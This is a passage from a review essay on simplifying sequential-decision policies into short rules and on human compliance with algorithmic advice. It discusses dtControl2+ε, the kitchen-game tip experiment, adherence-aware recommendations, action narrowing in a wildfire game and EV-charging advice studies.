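In prediction, many models look equally good partly because the data are limited and noisy. With an exact model of a task, researchers can calculate every policy's return, so near-ties between policies must come from the task itself. They arise when some choices barely affect the return or some situations rarely occur.

In *dtControl2+ε*, Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues (2026) found many such tasks. Their program shrinks a decision tree while keeping its return within a tolerance ε of the best possible. It first drops states in which even the worst play would lower the return by less than ε. It then deletes questions one at a time and recalculates the exact return after each deletion. The recalculated return therefore includes the full effect of a rare disaster, such as the open stairwell door, as long as the disaster is in the model.

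In one example, a robot on a hillside has to reach a repair site without hitting obstacles, and it sometimes slides downhill. An exact copy of the best policy needs a decision tree with 33 nodes. Leaving out decisions that don't affect the result reduces the tree to 21 nodes, and allowing the chance of success to fall by 0.001 reduces it to five. The remaining advice is to go up to the top edge, right to the far edge, and then down.

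The researchers tested the program on 38 standard problems. When the tolerance was 0.01, 30 of the trees had at most 15 nodes, and 18 consisted of a single action to take whenever it is available. In one problem, computers in a ring pass tokens around until only one token is left. This will happen whatever order they act in, so no advice is needed, yet an older version of the program produced a tree with 1,317 nodes.

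These results support the claim that near-ties are common, with two reservations. First, if the best policy succeeds less than 1% of the time, a tolerance of 0.01 allows any policy. Second, when a tree's action is unavailable, the program chooses at random, but a person told that "anything will do" may not. Suppose two rooms each have an exit and a door to the other room. Using the connecting door once does no harm, because the next room also has an exit. Someone who chooses at random will eventually get out, but someone who uses the connecting door every time never will.

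A task can have many good policies, however, without any of them being simple. Suppose a task has 1,000 equally common states and two actions. In 500 states, either action is fine. In the other 500, only one action is right, and a separate coin toss for each state decided which. There are 2⁵⁰⁰ perfect policies, but a short rule can't capture 500 coin tosses. About 10¹⁵ different rules can be written in 50 binary digits, and by Hoeffding's inequality, even the best of them would almost certainly be wrong in more than 30% of the 500 states where the choice matters. A simple policy can do well only if the choice hardly matters in the states where it differs from the best policy.

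A simple policy can also be hard to find even when one exists. The XOR task can be pictured as a square divided into quarters, where one action is right in two diagonally opposite quarters and the other action is right in the remaining two. A small tree solves it perfectly, but standard programs grow a tree one question at a time, and no first question looks useful on its own. As a result, VIPER's tree scored only 0.34.

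With more conditions, no short tree can handle the same pattern. Suppose a panel has ten lights, all patterns are equally likely, and the right button depends on whether an odd or even number of lights is on. A tree that checks nine lights leaves one unknown, and the right button still depends on it. So any tree up to nine questions deep does no better than guessing, and a perfect tree needs 1,024 endpoints. Yet the rule fits in one sentence that a person can follow: "Count the lights that are on, and press the left button if the number is odd."

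How much performance a simple policy gives up therefore depends on which conditions and actions the rules can include. Even a perfect search of the kitchen program's 36 rules could not have found the advice to leave a worker idle, because none of the rules contained it.

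## Whether people follow extracted advice and gain from it

The performance lost by using a simple policy is calculated assuming that people follow it exactly, but people who receive advice often don't. To gain from the tip "Server should cook twice", a player must understand it, which is easy, and then comply by giving the server two burgers to cook. *Compliance* means acting consistently with the advice one has seen. The player must also rearrange the rest of the round, because a server who spends most of it at the grill has little time for anything else. A player who complies perfectly can still lose time by handling the chopping and plating badly.

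### Two phases and four groups

The kitchen experiment had two phases. In phase I, people played without tips, and the tips for phase II came from their logs and votes. In phase II, Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned new players to see no tip, the algorithm's tip, the tip that got the most votes in phase I (from a list of 13 or 14), or the baseline's tip, which prescribes a move common in optimal play.

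| Group | Tip for the full kitchen | Tip for the kitchen without the chef |
|---|---|---|
| No tip | None | None |
| Algorithm | Chef should never plate | Server should cook twice |
| Players' vote | Strategically leave some workers idle | Server should cook once |
| Baseline | Chef should chop once | Sous-chef should plate twice |

The phase II analysis covers 1,317 people who played three rounds with the full team and 1,011 others who played two rounds with the full team and then four without the chef. All 1,011 saw the tip "Chef should never plate" in the first two rounds, including the group that later saw no tip. When the chef left, the researchers told everyone that the best strategy had changed. They did not say where any tip came from.

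The players were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They received ten cents per round and a bonus for speed. Without the chef, a perfect round of 34 ticks earned a bonus of 75 cents, 35 or 36 ticks earned 35 cents, and 37 or 38 ticks earned 15 cents.

### Results in the last round

The article and its online appendix give different figures for one of the main results. Players who saw the algorithm's tip in the full kitchen finished their last round in an average of 22.5 ticks according to the article and 22.99 according to the appendix. The figures below come from the appendix because it lists the averages for every group and round. The share of the gap closed is the number of ticks saved compared with no tip, divided by the difference between the no-tip average and a perfect round.

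| Group | Full kitchen (best possible: 20) | Gap closed | Without the chef (best possible: 34) | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tip | 23.86 | – | 37.82 | – |
| Algorithm | 22.99 | 23% | 37.14 | 18% |
| Players' vote | 24.06 | −5% | 37.62 | 5% |
| Baseline | 24.04 | −5% | 38.37 | −14% |

The algorithm's tip therefore closed about a fifth of the gap in each kitchen. Using the article's figure of 22.5 would raise this to 35% in the full kitchen. The article also states that the players' tips consistently improved performance, but according to the appendix, the group given those tips in the full kitchen finished slightly later than the group without a tip.

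The groups differed more in the share of people who played a perfect last round. In the full kitchen, 35% of players with the algorithm's tip did so, compared with 24% to 29% in the other groups. Without the chef, 19% of players with the tip did so, compared with less than 1% in the other groups.

These perfect rounds account for nearly all of the average gain in the understaffed kitchen. If 19% of the group finished in 34 ticks and the whole group averaged 37.14, the other 81% averaged about 37.9, which is no better than the group without a tip. Some of that 81% may have improved, since the people who reached 34 were probably stronger players to begin with. But the tip seems to have helped a minority a lot and most people little or not at all.

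The algorithm's tip also saved players about two rounds of practice in the understaffed kitchen, which is less than the article suggests. Bastani and colleagues write that players without a tip needed four rounds to reach the level that players with the tip reached in their first. But in the appendix, the group without a tip averaged 37.82 in its fourth round, while the group with the tip averaged 38.19 in its first round and 37.77 in its second.

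The published significance tests probably overstate how certain the differences are. Their degrees of freedom, which depend on how many people a test includes, match the size of one group instead of two. The researchers seem to have treated the average of the group with the algorithm's tip as an exact number, although it also varies by chance. Correcting this would shrink the test statistics by almost 30%. The algorithm's tip would still be clearly better than no tip and the baseline's tip in both kitchens, but its half-tick advantage over the players' tip in the understaffed kitchen would be borderline.

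### Why more people followed the wrong tip

The researchers counted players as complying if their moves in a round were consistent with the tip. By this measure, compliance rose from round to round in every group. Compliance with "Server should cook twice" more than doubled over the four rounds. Even so, more people followed "Server should cook once", which is wrong because it makes finishing in 34 ticks impossible.

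The players had spent the previous two rounds learning that the server should never cook. Letting the server cook two burgers is a much larger departure from that habit than letting the server cook one. In the survey after the game, one player dismissed the correct tip as "counterintuitive". Others wrote that they had ignored it until their own approach failed, then tried it and did better. An independent reader who classified the comments found significantly more negative ones about the algorithm's tip than about the players' tip.

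The high compliance with the players' tip doesn't mean that it changed what people did. Players who saw no tip let the server cook once about as often as players who were following that advice. A tip can improve the average only through people who would otherwise have acted differently, so roughly:

$$\text{average gain}\approx(\text{compliance with the tip}-\text{compliance without it})\times\text{ticks saved per changed player}$$

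The difference in brackets is close to zero for "Server should cook once". Fewer people follow "Server should cook twice", but hardly any of them would have played that way without the advice.

Bastani and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between how good a tip is and how many people follow it. The trade-off arises only when the best strategy is counterintuitive. In the full kitchen, the algorithm's tip was to keep the chef away from plating. Players can work this out by watching how long the chef takes to plate a burger, and 13% of phase I players had voted for it. The researchers expect people's own tips to work better than the algorithm's when the best strategy is intuitive, or so complicated that people can't work out the rest of it even with a tip.

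Distrust of algorithms can't explain the low compliance, because the players didn't know that an algorithm had chosen the tip. In a pilot, Bastani and colleagues told half the players that the tip came from an AI algorithm that had analysed past games. Compliance and finishing times did not differ significantly between the two groups, but only 90 people completed the pilot, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

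### Adjusting the rest of the round

To find out whether players adjusted the rest of their play, the researchers measured *cross-compliance*, which is acting consistently with advice one has not seen. In the understaffed kitchen, they checked whether every group's play matched each of the three tips and a fourth rule, "Server chops once", which is part of the best strategy but which nobody saw.

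Players who saw "Server should cook twice" also tended to have the sous-chef plate twice and the server chop once. Players who saw the baseline's tip followed that tip but not the other correct rules. Players who saw "Server should cook once" or no tip mainly followed "Server should cook once".

Bastani and colleagues conclude that their tip, combined with experience, led people to discover further strategies. But some of the pattern follows from the rules of the game. A server who cooks twice can't also cook exactly once, so compliance with the players' tip had to fall in this group as compliance with its own tip rose. Cooking two burgers also keeps the server busy for 24 ticks, which leaves the sous-chef to do most of the chopping and some of the plating. Players may have made these moves because nobody else was free, without understanding why they were good. This may make advice more useful,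 since a tip about one assignment can lead people to make other good assignments that it doesn't mention.

In the easier full kitchen, all the groups began to follow one another's tips as they gained experience. They also learned at about the same rate that the server should never cook, which none of their tips mentioned.

### Why a correct tip did harm

Players who saw the tip "Sous-chef should plate twice" finished half a tick later than players who saw no tip, although the tip is correct. According to the researchers, it applies too late in the round for players to try a different plan, and it doesn't address the bottleneck, which is cooking.

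The published working times suggest a more specific reason. Suppose the sous-chef chops three burgers and the server chops one, as in the best strategy. The table shows how many ticks of work each then has, depending on who cooks and who plates. It leaves out waiting and any time the game adds.

| | Server plates all four | Each plates two |
|---|---|---|
| Server cooks one burger | Sous-chef 30, server 19 | Sous-chef 34, server 17 |
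| Server cooks two burgers | Sous-chef 22, server 31 | Sous-chef 26, server 29 |

The tip to have the sous-chef plate twice is correct only if the server cooks two burgers. In that case the server is busier than the sous-chef, and the tip takes work off the server. If the server cooks only one, the sous-chef is already overloaded, and the tip adds four more ticks of work. Most players let the server cook at most once, so the advice they received didn't fit how they played.

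The scoring method doesn't fully protect against this. It assumes perfect play after each changed move, and a perfect player would have the server cook twice where that was still possible. The algorithm avoided the problem here because it ranked the cooking tip higher, and that tip happens to work without the plating tip.

In the full kitchen, the baseline's tip was "Chef should chop once". The tip is about an early move, so bad timing can't explain why it didn't help. A player can follow it and still let the chef spend six ticks plating a burger, which is the bigger mistake.

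### Paying people to comply

If low compliance were the main obstacle, getting more people to comply should bring large gains. The researchers tested this in a follow-up with the understaffed kitchen, for which they recruited 1,967 people and analysed 1,496. Everyone received the tip "Server should cook twice" at some point, and four of the five groups also received some encouragement:

- **Pay:** in the first two rounds without the chef, players received the maximum bonus if the server cooked twice.
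- **Social:** a message told players that most of the best players had adopted the rule.
- **Pay and social:** players received both.
- **Curriculum:** in the first round without the chef, players saw "Server should cook once", and only afterwards the correct tip.

The table compares results from the last round, when the payments had already stopped, with those of players who received only the tip. The article reports the changes in compliance as percentages, but its test statistics are consistent with percentage points.

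| Encouragement | Change in compliance | Ticks saved |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | +18 points | 0.4 |
| Social | +8 points | −0.2 |
| Pay and social | +13 points | 0.01 |

The curriculum made no meaningful difference to compliance. Comments in the survey suggested that the intermediate step had confused people.

The 0.4 ticks saved by payment would be a substantial addition to the tip's own saving, which was only about 0.7 ticks in the main experiment. Divided among the 18 in 100 players who changed their behaviour, the 0.4 becomes about 2.2 ticks each, more than half the distance to a perfect round. Bastani and colleagues nevertheless call the saving "mere" and conclude that compliance alone may not improve performance.

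The estimate is very uncertain. Its standard error is about 0.2 ticks, so the true saving could be anywhere from close to zero to 0.8 ticks. Combining pay with social pressure also raised compliance by 13 points but produced no measurable saving. The results fit the researchers' view that many people comply without knowing how to adjust the rest of the round, but they also fit a moderate benefit from compliance that the experiment was too small to measure.

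The payment may also have hindered learning. In those two rounds, a player who had the server cook twice received the maximum bonus however long the round took, so the player had no financial reason to work out how to combine the move with a fast finish. A bonus for complying on top of the usual bonus for speed would have been a better test.

### Who was left in the analysis

Many of the people who started the main experiment are missing from its results. Bastani and colleagues report that 2,025 people started phase II in the full kitchen and 1,965 started the version in which the chef leaves. The analysis leaves out 35% of the first group and 49% of the second, compared with only 8% and 14% in phase I.

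The researchers registered their reasons for exclusion in advance. They removed people who failed an attention check, didn't follow the instructions, gave an invalid identification code or took part more than once. They also removed people who didn't finish within 45 ticks. This last rule could distort the comparison, because the experiment measures speed and a tip can affect it. If a confusing tip makes some people extremely slow, excluding them hides the harm. If a good tip helps struggling players finish in time, they stay in the sample and worsen their group's average.

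Bastani and colleagues don't report exclusions by reason or by group. In the understaffed kitchen, the degrees of freedom of their tests imply that about 273 players remained in the group given the algorithm's tip, and between 244 and 247 in each of the other groups. If the groups started at equal size, that group lost fewer people, and the measured benefit of the tip could be too small. An analysis of everyone who started, with unfinished rounds counted as 50 ticks, would resolve much of this uncertainty.

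The game also makes learning unusually easy. It involves no chance, and every round in the same kitchen is identical, so a player who finds a perfect schedule can repeat it. A real kitchen manager gets different orders every evening. The players were also new to the task and earned a few dollars at most. An experienced worker might have stronger habits, more knowledge that the algorithm lacks, and more to lose by trying a strange move.

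### Advice for people who will follow only some of it

The kitchen algorithm looks for the tip that would help most if everyone followed it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, instead build partial compliance into the search for advice. They describe what a person really does as a mixture of two policies:

$$\pi_{\text{eff}}=\theta\,\pi_{\text{alg}}+(1-\theta)\,\pi_{\text{base}}$$

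Here π_alg is the recommended policy and π_base is what the person does without advice. The *adherence level* θ is the probability that the person follows the recommendation at each decision.

When a person follows only some of the advice, the resulting mixture of advice and habit can do worse than either policy alone. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show this with a five-state task, in which one state could represent a new treatment that a doctor isn't used to prescribing. The doctor's usual treatment is worth 0.50 points. The new treatment is worth 0.55 if the doctor follows it up correctly, but the doctor's habitual follow-up is wrong for it and brings the total to −0.45. The best advice for a perfectly obedient doctor is to start the new treatment and follow it up correctly.

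A doctor who follows each recommendation with probability θ can start the new treatment on the algorithm's advice and then return to the old follow-up. The expected result is

$$(1-\theta)\times0.50+\theta\,\big[\theta\times0.55+(1-\theta)\times(-0.45)\big]$$

| Adherence | Expected points |
|---|---|
| 0% (no advice followed) | 0.50 |
| 25% | 0.325 |
| 50% | 0.275 |
| 75% | 0.35 |
| 90% | 0.455 |
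| 95% | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0.55 |

Below 95% adherence, the doctor would do better with no advice. The best recommendation is therefore the usual treatment up to 95% adherence and the new one above it. (The paper's formula for this threshold gives 90%, but its formula for the expected result shows that the advice still does harm at 90%.) Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that for any adherence level strictly between 0% and 100%, there are tasks in which such harm is arbitrarily large.

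The advice does harm only if the doctor changes course halfway. A doctor who decides once, at the start, whether to follow all the advice ends up with either 0.55 or 0.50 and can't lose by receiving it. The mixture formula treats each decision to comply as independent of the last. But in the kitchen follow-up, people who had complied while being encouraged tended to keep complying, so real players probably fall somewhere between deciding once and deciding independently each time.

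### How the best recommendation changes with adherence

Finding the best advice for a given adherence level is no harder than finding the best policy. The program treats each recommendation as a gamble in which the recommended action happens with probability θ and the person's usual action happens otherwise. If π_base gives one action per state, the value of a state is then

$$V_\theta(s)=\theta\,\max_a Q_\theta(s,a)+(1-\theta)\,Q_\theta\big(s,\pi_{\text{base}}(s)\big)$$

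where Q_θ is the return to expect if the person keeps complying only part of the time. In the kitchen, using such values instead of those of perfect play would lower the score of a tip that leads to positions players handle badly.

The advice that is best for someone who always follows it remains best when adherence is slightly below 100%. As adherence falls further, the best advice switches to a different policy at a point that depends on the task and on what people do without advice. Advice adjusted to the adherence level never gives worse results than no advice, and its results never get worse as adherence rises.

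Grand-Clément and Pauphilet calculated where the jumps occur in two small simulated tasks. In one, an operator decides when to repair a machine that gradually wears out. In the other, a doctor chooses a low, medium or high dose for a patient whose health can get worse. The table shows the lowest adherence at which the standard advice is still best, and the largest share of the return lost by giving it when adherence is lower.

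| Usual behaviour | Standard advice is best from | Largest loss below that |
|---|---|---|
| Operator never repairs | 88% | 13.3% |
| Doctor always gives a low dose | 82% | 6.5% |
| Doctor always gives a medium dose | 51% | 1.0% |
| Doctor always gives a high dose | 20% | About 0% |

The standard advice for the machine is to repair it once it is fairly worn. An operator who often ignores this advice may let the machine break down, so it might be better to recommend repairs earlier, which gives the operator more chances to comply. The standard advice for the patient is a low dose in good health and a high dose in poor health. A doctor who always gives a high dose is already right when the patient's health is poor, which is when the dose matters most, so low adherence does almost no harm.

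The adherence level can also vary by action, as the kitchen results suggest it should. A program could assign "Server should cook twice" a lower probability of being followed than "Server should cook once" and compare the expected gains. These probabilities are hard to know in advance. If the adherence level is known only to lie within a range, the safest advice is whatever works best at the lowest value in that range.

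Past behaviour is evidence of adherence only when the advice differs from what the person would have done anyway. The high compliance with the players' tip is hard to interpret for the same reason. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet tested their method only in simulations, so it remains unknown whether people would gain more from adjusted advice than from standard advice.

### Removing bad choices instead of giving advice

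Another way to deal with low compliance is to prevent people from ignoring the algorithm. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tests a system that hides the worst actions and lets the person choose among the rest. The person has no rules to read or remember.

Their game shows a forest as a grid of 100 tiles, some of them on fire. At each step, the player puts out the fire on one tile, and the remaining fires may spread to neighbouring tiles. A fire burns for three steps unless the player puts it out. The goal is to save as many tiles as possible.

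A neural network trained by reinforcement learning gives every burning tile a Q-value, and the system rescales these so that the worst option has a value of 0 and the best has a value of 1. Apart from a small random adjustment, the player can choose any tile that satisfies

$$\tilde q(s,a)\ge 1-\varepsilon$$

where q̃ is the rescaled value. If ε is 0, the player can do only what the network considers best. If ε is 1, every burning tile is available. The random adjustment ensures that a small change in ε causes only a limited change in the average result, so a program can search for the best setting by testing a few values and concentrating on the promising ones.

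In the study, 1,600 people played 16,000 games with different settings. The best setting was around 0.1, which leaves only tiles that the network rates nearly as highly as its first choice. At that setting, people did 29.65% better than people who could choose any tile, and 2.31% better than the network playing alone.

Most of this improvement came from the network. The score is a count of tiles lost to fire, so the figures imply that the network alone would have reduced losses by about 28%. Human choice added less than two percentage points. The researchers also picked the best of dozens of settings using the same games, which tends to exaggerate a small advantage. They report, however, that the advantage over the network alone was statistically significant.

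The improvement over unaided play in the wildfire game can't be compared directly with those in the kitchen game, although it looks much larger. The wildfire percentage refers to tiles lost, and the games differ in how badly people play without help. It is fairer to compare each result with the best available policy. In the kitchen game, the algorithm's tips closed about a fifth of the gap between unaided players and perfect play. In the wildfire game, people whose choices were narrowed did slightly better than the network guiding them.

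The narrowing system has to monitor every state and control which actions are available, whereas a tip can be written on paper. Straitouri and colleagues didn't test how people played after the restrictions ended, so we don't know whether the players learned anything. A hard restriction also prevents people from using knowledge the algorithm lacks, unless the action they want is still available. The study used a single toy game, and the researchers say tests on real tasks are needed.

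### When the advice stops

The kitchen experiment also can't show whether people remember a tip, because the tip stayed on the screen in every round it was meant for. Park Sinchaisri, one of the kitchen researchers, has since studied this with Philippe Blaettchen. Sinchaisri (2025) presented their first results in a November talk, *From Multihoming to Algorithm Interactions*.

In their game, people drive an electric car through a series of stops and decide how much to charge it at each one. Traffic is uncertain, leaving the road to charge takes 30 minutes, and running out of power adds 300 minutes. Charging also slows down as the battery fills. The best plan is therefore sometimes to charge enough for two stretches of road and sometimes enough for only one.

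A study with 102 people compared two kinds of advice. Precise advice gave a number ("You should charge X%"), while broad advice told people to charge just enough for this stretch and the next one. Precise advice improved results immediately, but results got worse again when the advice stopped. Afterwards, 34% of the people who had received precise advice kept to the best strategy, compared with 56% of those who had received broad advice.

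Precise advice is a policy's output in a single state. Broad advice is closer to a rule that a person can reuse, so the result gives some support to extracting rules instead of telling people what to do at each step. The percentages are rough, though, because about 50 people received each kind of advice.

A later study with 400 people again found an advantage for broad advice when the route stayed familiar but the traffic changed. The advantage disappeared on an unfamiliar route. It also disappeared when the researchers explained the reason for the advice, because people with precise advice then did as well as those with broad advice. The explanation was itself an if-then rule, which told people that if the next few stretches together required less than half a battery, they should charge for all of them in one stop. Each of the 12 combinations of advice, explanation and route had about 33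 people, so a moderate difference could easily have gone unnoticed.

Sinchaisri also listed a project on AI tips for multiple agents as in progress, with no results. The talk included a field experiment with a food delivery company in 30 Thai cities, but it compares ways of paying drivers and doesn't involve giving them advice.

The evidence from workplaces concerns recommendations for individual decisions. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a field experiment in which merchants overrode a data-driven tool 71% of the time, which reduced profitability by almost 6%. They also describe a study in Alibaba's warehouses, where an algorithm recommended a box size for each order. Workers sometimes chose a smaller box because they could fold or compress items, which the algorithm did not take into account. When the researchers changed the recommendations for orders where workers were likely to overrule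 them, non-compliance fell by 19% and packing time by 4.5%.
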